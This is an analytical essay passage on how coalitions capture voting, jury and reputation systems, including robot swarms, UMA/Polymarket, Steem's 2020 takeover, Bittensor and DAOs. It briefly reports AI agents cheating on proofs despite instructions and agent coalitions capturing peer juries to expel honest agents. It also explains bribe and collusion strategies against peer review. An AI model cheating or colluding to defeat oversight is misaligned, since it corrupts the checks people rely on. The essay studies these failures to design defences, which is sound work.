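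About every eight minutes, the robots look for suspicious estimates. If at least half of them, and no fewer than five, ask for a vote, each eligible robot submits a list of suspects. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. The liars also vote, naming the honest robots whose estimates are closest to the average. A newcomer can vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten.

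In the experiment on takeovers, 12 honest robots faced a stream of lying newcomers. Pairs arrived after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and another pair arrived whenever the swarm removed a robot. Even a correct expulsion therefore left the swarm with one more liar than before.

When newcomers could vote after contributing one estimate, the liars voted out many of the original robots and at times made up the whole swarm. Only the original robots could add blocks to the swarm's blockchain, so removing them could also stop the voting. When newcomers had to contribute ten, liars still reached 80% of the swarm, but the honest robots kept removing them before they could take control. In the last 15 minutes, when no more liars arrived, their share fell below a third.

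Making newcomers wait longer, until they had contributed ten estimates, also reduced the share of honest robots that the swarm expelled in all three experiments. But the swarm still expelled many honest robots when half the newcomers were liars, especially if the liars were subtle. The tiles lay in clusters, so honest robots in different places saw different things and some looked like outliers. The robots also treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and honest estimates become nearly identical as the swarm approaches the right answer.

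Zakir and colleagues ran each simulated case ten times and saw similar changes in the swarm's size in single runs with real robots. The liars in these tests lied from the start, but patient attackers could send in robots that report honestly until they have the vote. Zakir and colleagues suggest that voters could judge a robot's full history, though voters in the experiments looked only at recent estimates.

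The swarm also divided an expelled robot's tokens among the robots that had voted against it. This gives a robot that seeks tokens a reason to join any accusation that looks likely to succeed.

### Paying jurors to agree with the majority

Some systems deliberately pay jurors to agree with each other. Kleros, a dispute-resolution service on Ethereum, draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to the tokens they have deposited. Jurors who vote against the final verdict lose part of their deposit to those who voted for it. UMA, which settles questions of fact for other blockchain programs, puts disputes to a vote among everyone who has staked its tokens. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake to the majority.

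The reasoning for paying jurors when their votes agree is that jurors who cannot talk to one another have to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is the most obvious guess. The payment therefore encourages them to study the evidence, even if nobody can check whether the verdict is right.

But the payment rewards jurors for correctly guessing how the others will vote, even when the others are wrong. Suppose a juror discovers that a shipping record is forged and thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the others have missed it. If the reward is $10, the juror expects $7 for voting that the record is genuine and $3 for voting that it is forged.

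Appeals can correct some mistakes. In Kleros, each appeal goes to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so a jury of 5 is followed by one of 11. In the 100-agent community, the larger jury would cut the chance that a coalition of 30 gains control from 15.8% to 6.6%, but only if the losing side could afford to appeal. Because Kleros pays jurors according to the final verdict, the first jurors also have to guess how a later jury would vote.

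### A bribe that never has to be paid

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described how an attacker could corrupt this kind of vote at no cost. Buterin credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Jurors earn P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises P plus a small extra amount, ε, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. The payoffs for a juror are:

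| Juror's vote | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | P | 0 |
| False answer, no bribe | 0 | P |
| False answer, with the bribe | P + ε | P |

Without the bribe, a juror does best by matching the others, but the bribe makes the false answer pay more whatever the others do. If P is $10 and ε is $1, a juror who votes for the false answer gets $11 instead of $10 when the true answer wins, and $10 instead of nothing when it loses. Jurors who care only about money will therefore all vote for the false answer, so it wins and the attacker owes nothing.

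The attacker can make the promise believable by putting the money in a smart contract that pays automatically. On a jury of 21, at most ten jurors can vote for the false answer and still lose, so a deposit of $110 covers every possible claim. The attacker gets the deposit back if the attack works. If jurors in the minority also lose a $50 stake, the attacker has to offer each juror $61, but still pays nothing if the attack succeeds.

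The attack becomes expensive if enough jurors refuse the bribe. If 11 of the 21 vote for the truth regardless, the attacker may have to pay the other ten a total of $110 and still lose the case. Even selfish jurors could agree on this split. If one of the 11 switched, the false answer would win and that juror would still get $10, so none of them would gain by switching. But the jurors would have to agree on who votes which way, and if even one of the 11 voted the wrong way by mistake, the attacker would win for free.

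A secret ballot offers better protection if jurors cannot prove how they voted even when they want to, because the attacker then can't tell whom to pay. Systems that publish each juror's vote after the count give the attacker that proof.

### Paying for informative reports

Paying jurors to agree can fail even when nobody offers a bribe. Suppose 90% of translations are good, and a careful juror judges a translation correctly 80% of the time. If one juror finds a translation bad, there is still a 62% chance that a second careful juror will call it good, because most translations are good and the first juror may be wrong. A juror paid to match the other will therefore say "good" despite its own finding.

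Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), corrects for this. It treats each juror's report as a forecast of what another juror will say. In the example, a report of "good" counts as a forecast that the other juror will say "good" with a probability of 78%, and a report of "bad" counts as a forecast of 62%. If q is the forecast, the juror earns

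100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the other says "good"

100 × (1 − q²) if the other says "bad"

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to earn the most by giving its true belief. The payments are:

| Juror's report | Other juror says "good" | Other juror says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 95.3 | 38.6 |
| Bad | 85.2 | 62.1 |

A juror that finds the translation bad now expects 76.3 points for saying so and 73.5 for calling it good. A juror that finds it good also does best by reporting its opinion honestly. The community doesn't need an answer key, but it needs to know how common good translations are and how often jurors make mistakes.

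A juror benefits from honesty only if the other jurors are honest too. If everyone always says "good", each juror gets 95.3 points, compared with an average of 81.3 if everyone is honest. No juror gains by changing its answer alone, so always saying "good" is an equilibrium, even though the reports contain no information. Always saying "bad" is another equilibrium, although each juror gets only 62.1 points.

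People find these equilibria in practice. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants in a repeated online peer-prediction game often settled on answers that revealed nothing, while most players who were not paid by peer prediction told the truth.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a way to pay jurors less for uninformative answers. Jurors judge several pieces of work, and the community pays two jurors only for how much more often their reports match on the same piece than on different pieces. In the translation example, honest jurors' reports match 68% of the time on the same translation and 61.5% of the time on different translations, so they earn 6.5 points out of 100. Jurors who always say "good" match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

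Jurors can still collude by basing their answers on something irrelevant. Suppose they all say "good" when a translation has an even number of words and "bad" when it has an odd number. Their answers always match on the same translation but only about half the time on different ones, which earns them 50 points. Agents running on the same language model may do something similar without colluding, because they make the same mistakes, which look like shared knowledge. Trusted members could catch this by judging a sample of the work, but the community would have to decide whom to trust.

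### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

A dispute in March 2025 tested majority-rewarded voting with real money. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to decide which bets have won. At the time, anyone could propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond, and the outcome stood unless somebody challenged it. If a challenge led to a dispute, UMA's token holders voted on the outcome.

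One market took about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reported that the market's implied chance of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not reached one. UMA's vote settled the question as "yes".

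The journalist Colin Wu called this a governance attack. According to Wu, as relayed by ForkLog, a large holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, 25% of the votes, and profited from the false result. If the 25% figure is right, the holder also needed the support of at least a third of the other votes. Some of those voters may have believed that "yes" was correct, or expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. The result alone does not show why they voted that way.

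Polymarket admitted that the question had been settled too soon and against its users' expectations, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds (also recorded in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). It stood by UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules.

Some rules have changed since then. In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications of its questions in the voting app, so that all voters would have the same information. In July, Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025) proposed a new contract for Polymarket, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that the contract lets Polymarket accept proposed outcomes only from a list of approved accounts.

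To get on the list, an account must have made at least five proposals in the past six months and been right more than 95% of the time, according to UMA's *Default proposer whitelist*. One mistake therefore disqualifies an account with 20 or fewer proposals. Newcomers can build a record on questions that do not use the list. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported 177 approved accounts in November, and a fall of 59% in incorrect proposals and 68% in disputes in the first month. Those figures compare two periods, so a change in the kinds of questions people were betting on may explain part of the drop.

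The new list should prevent many careless proposals, but UMA's token holders still decide disputes, by the same kind of vote that produced the Ukraine verdict. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) presents their role as a way to keep dispute resolution open and decentralised.

In June 2026, another dispute, over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", stalled a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

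### DeepMind's AI juries

Google DeepMind tested juries of AI agents in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper posted on 4 December 2026. The study followed an experiment that The Next Web described in September in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. In that experiment, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. One agent found a way to cheat, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing others, boycotting them or filing complaints.

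The December study also used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but most agents ran on versions of Gemini 4. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* reports more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without governance, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of all proofs and accumulated in the agents' shared library. When the agents could review one another's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without sanctioning any honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

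Peer juries failed when a coordinated coalition held around half of the system. Once the coalition controlled the verdicts, it could get honest agents expelled. Takeovers were harder when the juries were independent or consisted of designated "police".

The arithmetic of random juries predicts failure when a coalition makes up about half the community, though small juries can fail earlier. A coalition of 40% would hold a majority on almost a quarter of juries of 11, and wrongly expelling a few honest members would improve its odds.

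The perfect record against fraud is encouraging, but formal mathematics is unusually easy for a jury because software can check much of the evidence. Jurors judging a translation would make more mistakes. The simulations also averaged only about six runs per condition, and a failure that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 50% chance of not appearing in six runs.

The choice of model may also matter. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe an earlier simulated town, built by the company Emergence AI, where the same starting conditions led to stable, deliberative government with some models and to the death of every agent with others.

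### Who chooses the independent jurors

An independent jury protects a community only if the coalition does not control who sits on it. If members elect the jurors by majority vote, a coalition of 51 can fill every seat. A fair lottery would give the same coalition control of only slightly more than half of the juries. If a founder or host appoints the jurors, the community depends on that person's honesty, as the agents did in the single-host town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated.

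Whoever runs a lottery can also rig it. If the organiser can secretly repeat the draw, a coalition of 20 needs about 6,600 tries on average to get a majority on a jury of 21, and a computer can make that many almost instantly. Members can prevent this by each committing to a secret number, then revealing the numbers and combining them to select the jury. But the last member to reveal can work out the result first, and may withhold its number if it dislikes the jury. If the community then draws again, a coalition of 30 can raise its chance of controlling a jury of 5 from 15.8% to 29%.

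How long jurors serve also matters. Suppose the community draws five police by lot to decide the next 100 cases. A coalition of 30 has a 15.8% chance of controlling all 100 cases and otherwise controls none. If the community draws a new jury for each case, the coalition will control about 16. A standing police force therefore makes it less likely that there will be any wrongful verdicts, but a captured one can expel enough honest members to make the takeover permanent. Fixed terms would limit the damage, as long as the captured police could not influence the choice of their successors.

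Jurors from outside the community do not gain votes by expelling its members, but they may know little about the work and can still take bribes. Their owners may do business with one side. If they run on the same model as the accused or the accuser, they may make the same mistakes.

A community could require both a peer jury and an outside jury to approve an expulsion. If a coalition controls 23.5% of peer juries and 15% of outside juries, and control of one is independent of control of the other, it can expel an innocent member in only 3.5% of cases. But because either jury could block an expulsion, the coalition could protect its own guilty members in 35% of cases.

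## When reputation or stake becomes voting power

A lottery gives every member the same chance of judging a case. Many communities instead give more say to members with better records or larger stakes, on the theory that they judge better or have more to lose. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes weighting votes by reputation for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. In a simulation of 100 agents, some of them malicious, lazy or broken, reputation weighting raised the share of accepted entries that were good from 79.4% to 82.6%. With more hostile agents, it raised the share from 73.8% to 80.7%.

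When a higher reputation brings a member more votes as well as more work, that member's lead in reputation can keep growing even if its work is no better than anyone else's.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose three bookkeepers in the 100-agent community do equally good work, but luck has brought them 12, 10 and 8 good ratings. Each round brings 30 jobs, and each job earns one more good rating. Clients prefer well-known bookkeepers, and share out the jobs in proportion to the square of each one's ratings. In the first round, A gets 30 × 144/(144 + 100 + 64), or about 14 jobs, B gets 10 and C gets 6. Repeating the calculation gives these totals, rounded to whole ratings:

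| After round | A | B | C | A's share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 8 | 40% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 26 | 20 | 14 | 43% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 42 | 29 | 19 | 47% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 60 | 37 | 23 | 50% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 79 | 45 | 25 | 53% | 0.24 |

If ratings count as votes among the three, A can set the rules alone after the fourth round, even though nobody has cheated. It might reserve large jobs for bookkeepers with at least 50 ratings and sincerely believe this protects clients. B and C would then fall further behind.

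If clients choose in simple proportion to ratings, A's expected share stays at 40%, but luck can still produce large gaps. Suppose two new agents have one rating each, and every new job goes to one of them at random, with odds proportional to their ratings. In the long run, every possible split of the work is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one agent ends up with more than three quarters of it. If both start with ten ratings, the chance is less than 2%. The first few jobs matter most, so a community can reduce the role of luck by sharing out newcomers' early jobs evenly.

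Johnson's protocol contains a similar loop. An agent gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision, and agents with more reputation have more influence over that decision. Johnson argues that honest agents will gain more reputation than dishonest ones, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. If a coalition held most of the weight, the same rule would reward agents for voting with the coalition and reduce the influence of those who voted honestly.

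### Entrenched leaders in wikis

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy". He argued that as a membership organisation grows, a small group of early members monopolises power and its interests diverge from those of other members. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, with data on every edit from 2004 to April 2010. Anyone could open an account on these wikis.

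They found that larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors (about a 2.7-fold increase, if the logarithm is natural) reduced the odds of an appointment by 19%. Existing administrators also did more of the administrative work in larger wikis. After controlling for the total amount of that work, a 1% increase in registered contributors went with a 3% increase in the administrators' contributions to it.

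Administrators in larger wikis also undid more edits by experienced contributors. A 1% increase in accounts was associated with a 5% increase in these reversals, after allowing for how much the experienced contributors edited. Shaw and Hill take this as a sign that leaders' interests had diverged from those of other members. But the records don't show why administrators undid the edits, and larger wikis may have more disputes over content.

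The results are averages, and some wikis remained more democratic than others. Shaw and Hill left the reasons for further research. The comparison of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias suggests one may be how easily new people can gain the right to appoint administrators.

Communities of AI agents may be more prone to entrenchment than human ones. Human administrators eventually lose interest or leave, while a software agent can hold office for as long as its owner pays to run it.

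### Decay and term limits

Letting old ratings expire weakens early members only if they have stopped getting work. Suppose the community halves everyone's old ratings each round and clients choose the three bookkeepers as before. A's share passes 50% after two rounds instead of four, because new work is distributed more unequally than old ratings and decay gives the new work more weight.

Decay may not even reduce the influence of inactive members. Johnson's protocol keeps a count of good outcomes, α, and bad ones, β, both starting at 1, and scores each agent as

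r = α / (α + β)

Both counts shrink at the same rate while an agent is inactive, so the score stays the same. An agent with 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones has a score of 0.89, and still has it after 300 idle rounds. Its next bad outcome would then lower the score to 0.75, compared with 0.88 without decay. Decay therefore makes the agent easier to demote if it returns and performs badly, but doesn't reduce the part of its voting weight that comes from this score while it is inactive.

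Term limits remove office-holders however active they are. They also force out experienced members, and they depend on knowing who is behind each identity. If nobody may serve more than six months a year, a principal with two identities can hold the same office all year. A coalition of real people can also pass the office among its members.

### Caps and square-root voting

A community can also limit the voting power of large holdings. Under a cap, anything above a fixed amount doesn't count. Under square-root voting, a member with 100 units of reputation or stake gets 10 votes, and a member with 4 units gets 2. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that moving from proportional to square-root voting improves both the Gini and the Nakamoto coefficients.

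The improvement depends on each holder using one account. Someone who splits W units equally among k accounts gets k × √(W/k) votes, which equals √(kW), so the total grows with the number of accounts. The table shows how many votes 100 units bring under four rules:

| Rule | One account with 100 units | Ten accounts with 10 each | 100 accounts with 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 100 | 100 |
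| Cap of 10 votes per account | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| One vote per account | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If members can split their units among several accounts, square-root voting can leave a community worse off than proportional voting. Suppose one member has 100 units and nine others have 9 each. The large member has 55% of the votes under proportional voting and 27% under square-root voting. If it splits its units equally among 100 accounts and the others do not split theirs, its share under square-root voting rises to 79%.

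Suppose a rule f converts the units in an account into votes. Members gain nothing by splitting or merging accounts only if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for any two holdings x and y. If more units also never bring fewer votes, then votes must be proportional to units. So a community that cannot tell which accounts share an owner has to choose between a rule that favours large holders and one that they can get round by splitting their units across accounts. Verified identities would prevent one person from voting through 100 accounts, but a large holder could still lend units to other people and tell them how to vote.

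Johnson's protocol caps each agent's voting weight, but Johnson warns that an adversary can get round the cap by spreading its influence over several identities. The protocol gives new identities only a minimum weight, but creating thousands of them costs an AI operator almost nothing. Johnson also acknowledges that agents with more computing power can take part more often and so earn more reputation. The proposed remedies are to charge for identities and hold the operators behind them accountable.

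The simulation did not test splitting, because its population was fixed. Its low inequality is also weak evidence for the design, since the Gini coefficient for reputation was 0.105 under the full protocol and 0.103 when the community accepted every entry without review. A separate limit on "farming" reputation spread influence more evenly but slightly reduced accuracy. Without it, the coefficient rose to 0.124, and the share of accepted entries that were good rose from 82.6% to 83.8%.

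*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a progressive tax against monopolies in agent economies. If the tax rate depended on the size of each account, owners would again gain by splitting their accounts. Ruan also proposes having separate bodies make the rules, do the work and judge the results. That would address the loop more directly, because an agent that won more work would not gain votes on the rules as a result. The separation would fail if one principal controlled agents in all three bodies. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical case but does not test it.

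### How Steem changed hands in 44 minutes

Steem used proportional voting, so nobody could gain votes by splitting tokens among accounts. Its weakness was a large stake held by Steemit Inc., the company that launched the blockchain. Steemit had created these tokens for itself at the start and promised never to use them to elect witnesses. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) puts the stake at about 20% of the supply, while *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* reports 30%. Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company in February 2020 and did not repeat the promise.

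On 24 February, the witnesses installed new software that stopped the stake from voting. One community member said in The Block's *Tron takeover?* that the tokens had always been meant to attract users and build the community. Steemit's new management called the freeze "criminal" because it took away an owner's property rights. Both sides had a reasonable argument. The stake threatened everyone else's control of the blockchain, but a committee of about 20 witnesses had disabled a member's votes before the member had cast any.

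Sun's side needed other tokens to reverse the freeze and got them from cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold tokens for their customers. According to The Block, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex together converted more than 42 million tokens into voting power. *HF 22.5*, a post written that day by the Steem user apshamilton, lists 32 million for Binance, 10 million for Huobi and 2.2 million for Poloniex.

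The Li and colleagues study reconstructed the takeover of 2 March from the blockchain's own records:

1. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts converted tokens worth about $7.5 million into voting power. They and six other accounts assigned their votes to a single proxy.
2. In the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had previously had almost no support. They took all 20 elected seats.
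3. In the last nine minutes, the new witnesses reversed the freeze, and Steemit's original stake began voting for them too.

The exchanges controlled the votes, while their customers bore most of the risk. Supporters of stake-weighted voting argue that large holders will vote responsibly because they would suffer most if the system failed, but this reasoning did not apply to the exchanges. Steem's rules locked converted tokens for 13 weeks, so customers might have been unable to withdraw them. Steemit planned an emergency change to cut the lock period to between one and three days.

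Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the exchange had thought the change was a routine upgrade and had received no payment. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes. By then the original stake could vote again, so Sun's side no longer depended on the exchanges as it had at the start.

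Steem was easier to take over because many of its tokens were not being used to vote. *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) found that only about half of Steem's tokens were locked for voting before March 2020. The share then jumped to about 65%, which suggests that the takeover used around 15% of the supply. Steemit had promised to return governance after four to six weeks, but the study found that one voter dominated nearly the whole committee for months.

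### Why one coalition won every seat

Each Steem account could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carried the account's full weight. An attacker with just over half the tokens could therefore win all 20 seats. If the attacker has 51 tokens and the rest of the community has 49, the attacker can give 20 candidates 51 votes each, while no other candidate can get more than 49, even if everyone else cooperates.

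In practice, an attacker may need far less than half of the voting power. Li and colleagues found that more than half of Steem's voters chose fewer than three candidates, so the community left most of its possible votes unused.

The study calculated how much harder a takeover would be under other rules. Changing Steem's software required approval from 17 witnesses, so defenders could block a change by holding four of the 20 elected seats. If each account could vote for only four candidates, defenders with 49 tokens could give 49 votes to each of four candidates. The attacker would need at least 49 votes for each of 17 candidates, or 833 votes in total, which would take about 208 tokens at four votes each.

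In general, an attacker facing defenders with p tokens would need

17p / 4 = 4.25p

compared with about p when accounts could vote for 30 candidates. Making accounts divide their weight among candidates, as in cumulative voting, would give the same protection. An attacker could not get round either rule by opening more accounts, because each token would still bring the same total number of votes.

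Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, found that lowering the number of votes allowed per account makes a takeover more expensive only until the limit reaches four, so the one-vote rule that some blockchains adopted may be unnecessary.

The drawback is that a minority could block decisions more easily. With four votes per token, members with 49 tokens trying to fill 17 seats could give each of their candidates about 11.5 votes. A holder with 12 tokens could give four candidates 12 votes each, enough to win four seats and block every change. A stake as large as Steemit's might therefore have been able to block changes to the blockchain without being able to take it over.

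The figure of 4.25 also assumes that defenders cooperate perfectly. Li and colleagues used past votes to estimate what would happen if defenders did not, assuming that voters allowed fewer votes would keep the candidates they had supported longest. Steem and Tron were still safer with fewer votes per account. EOSIO, a similar blockchain whose voters had more varied preferences, was safest with 30 votes per account.

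After the takeover, a well-known Steem member posted a list of candidates to support, and the community cast or reassigned nearly 40,000 votes within a day, about a hundred times the usual number. Ten days later, every candidate on the list was in the top 25, but the community had not regained control.

In December 2021, EOSIO's elected block producers stopped its founding company, Block.one, from moving a stake of about 6% of the supply to another company. Li and colleagues attribute the different outcome from the Steemit case to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. But Block.one's stake was also much smaller than Steemit's, and no group of exchanges intervened to release it.

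### Leaving with a copy: the fork to Hive

Many members left because they could not win the votes they needed. They planned to launch a new blockchain, Hive, on 20 March 2020 as a direct copy of Steem with a few small upgrades, according to The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020). CoinDesk (2020) reports that Hive copied all the posts and balances except those that Steemit had controlled.

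The fork succeeded where the freeze had failed, because Steemit's stake gave Sun's side no votes on Hive. Members kept their posts and tokens and did not need Sun's permission to leave. They could do this because almost everything they valued was in a public record that anyone could copy.

But the activity split between the two blockchains. Ba (2023) counted operations on both from the fork to January 2021:

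| Operations | Steem | Hive | Hive's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social (such as follows, votes and comments) | 79 million | 206 million | 72% |
| Financial (such as transfers and savings) | 10.3 million | 4.0 million | 28% |

Most of the social activity moved to Hive, while most of the financial activity stayed on Steem. The operation counts do not measure how many people moved, because automated accounts can produce many operations and users could be active on both blockchains.

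A fork also copies most of the old inequality. If a community removes a stake worth 20% of the total and copies everything else, each remaining holder's share rises by a quarter, so someone with 8% now has 10%. The fork's organisers decide whose balances to leave out. On Hive they used that power against a hostile owner, but a coalition could use it to expel honest members.

Leaving would be harder for the 100-agent community. Suppose 49 members leave after a coalition of 51 takes control. They can take the ratings and verdicts with them, but must persuade outside clients to follow. Unless members trade with the other group, the split also cuts the number of possible trading pairs by about half, from 4,950 to 2,451.

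### How Bittensor combines validators' scores

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work and is divided into markets called subnets. In each subnet, "miners" do a task such as answering prompts, and "validators" score the results. Lui and Sun (2025) describe in *Bittensor Protocol* how the network turns these scores into payments. As of early 2025, miners received 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators and their backers another 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%.

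For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake, and reduces any higher score to that level. It then multiplies each validator's resulting score by that validator's stake, adds up the results, and pays the miner in proportion to the total.

Suppose honest validators give miner X a score of 0.2 and miner Y a score of 0.8. A coalition that owns X gives X a score of 1 and Y a score of 0. If the coalition holds 40% of the stake, the majority supports no score above 0.2 for X, so the network cuts the coalition's 1 to 0.2. X's total is then 0.2, and Y's is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so X gets 29% of the miners' payments. The same calculation with other stakes gives:

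| Coalition's stake | X's payment without clipping | X's payment with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 36% | 24% |
| 40% | 52% | 29% |
| 49% | 59% | 33% |
| 51% | 61% | 100% |

Clipping removes most of the gain from inflated scores while honest validators hold more than half of the stake. It doesn't stop a minority from giving rivals unfairly low scores, so X's payment still rises a little. Once the coalition has a majority, clipping cuts the honest scores for Y to 0 as outliers, which helps the coalition take everything. A simple weighted average would have left Y with 39%.

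Validators also earn more when their scores match the consensus. In a captured subnet, an honest validator would lose income by reporting what it found, much as minority voters do when token holders vote on questions of fact.

### Who holds Bittensor's stake

Lui and Sun analysed 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, using daily records from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

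These figures include miners, who do not score anyone. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also report the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. Its median for validators was 0.06, which is what about 17 validators with equal stakes would produce (1/0.06). This is less extreme than the headline figure, but a coalition would still need only a few members. One owner could also control several of the wallets.

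Stake predicted rewards better than performance did. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake in most subnets, and 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. But the formula they give for miners' payments does not include miners' own stakes, so the correlation with stake may arise partly because successful miners keep the tokens they earn. Their performance measure, a score that depends on validators' agreement, may also fail to reflect the quality of the work.

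Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets. Inequality does not have to grow with size and age, then, although wikis did become more oligarchic as they grew. The two studies measured different things, and a subnet's stake can spread among more holders while the same few validators still decide the scores.

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But they applied the cap to existing wallets, and a large holder could avoid it by moving stake into new ones.

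The records end the day before Bittensor introduced an upgrade called Dynamic TAO, which changed how it values subnets. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to affect concentration, so their figures may not describe the network in 2026.

### Token votes in 2026

Voting power is similarly concentrated in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions by token vote. Many DAOs let token holders delegate their votes to a representative. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues measured the delegated votes in 52 DAOs on 5 October 2026 (*Systematizing DAO Governance*, 2026). The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of these votes, and the ten largest together held a median of about 98%.

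Many DAOs also require a minimum number of votes, or quorum, for a decision to count. The researchers could compare the quorum with delegates' holdings in 38 DAOs, and in about two thirds of these the largest delegate could meet it alone. Others could still defeat a proposal by voting against it, but if most of them don't vote, that delegate may be able to pass it alone.

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token ownership in the large DAOs Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap. After delegation, the coefficients for voting power were all above 0.94. Delegation did little to spread power in these DAOs, though it can help members who lack the time to study every proposal. Because tiny accounts inflate the Gini coefficient, the delegates' shares of voting power are a better guide to who could control a vote.

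Madhwal and colleagues emphasise that their figures do not show that anyone has coordinated or captured a DAO. They could not tell which delegates shared an owner, so control may be more concentrated than it appears. Some of the most concentrated DAOs may also be largely dormant, since only 25 of the 54 in the full sample had completed a vote in the previous year.

Other rules can limit what a dominant delegate does with its votes. Some DAOs have a timelock, which delays carrying out a decision after the vote so members have time to object or leave. Steem's new witnesses reversed the freeze within nine minutes of winning their seats. A delay of several weeks would have let the exchanges withdraw their votes before the original stake could be used. Some DAOs give a small emergency committee the power to pause or cancel decisions, which can stop a hostile takeover but gives a coalition another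 small group to capture.
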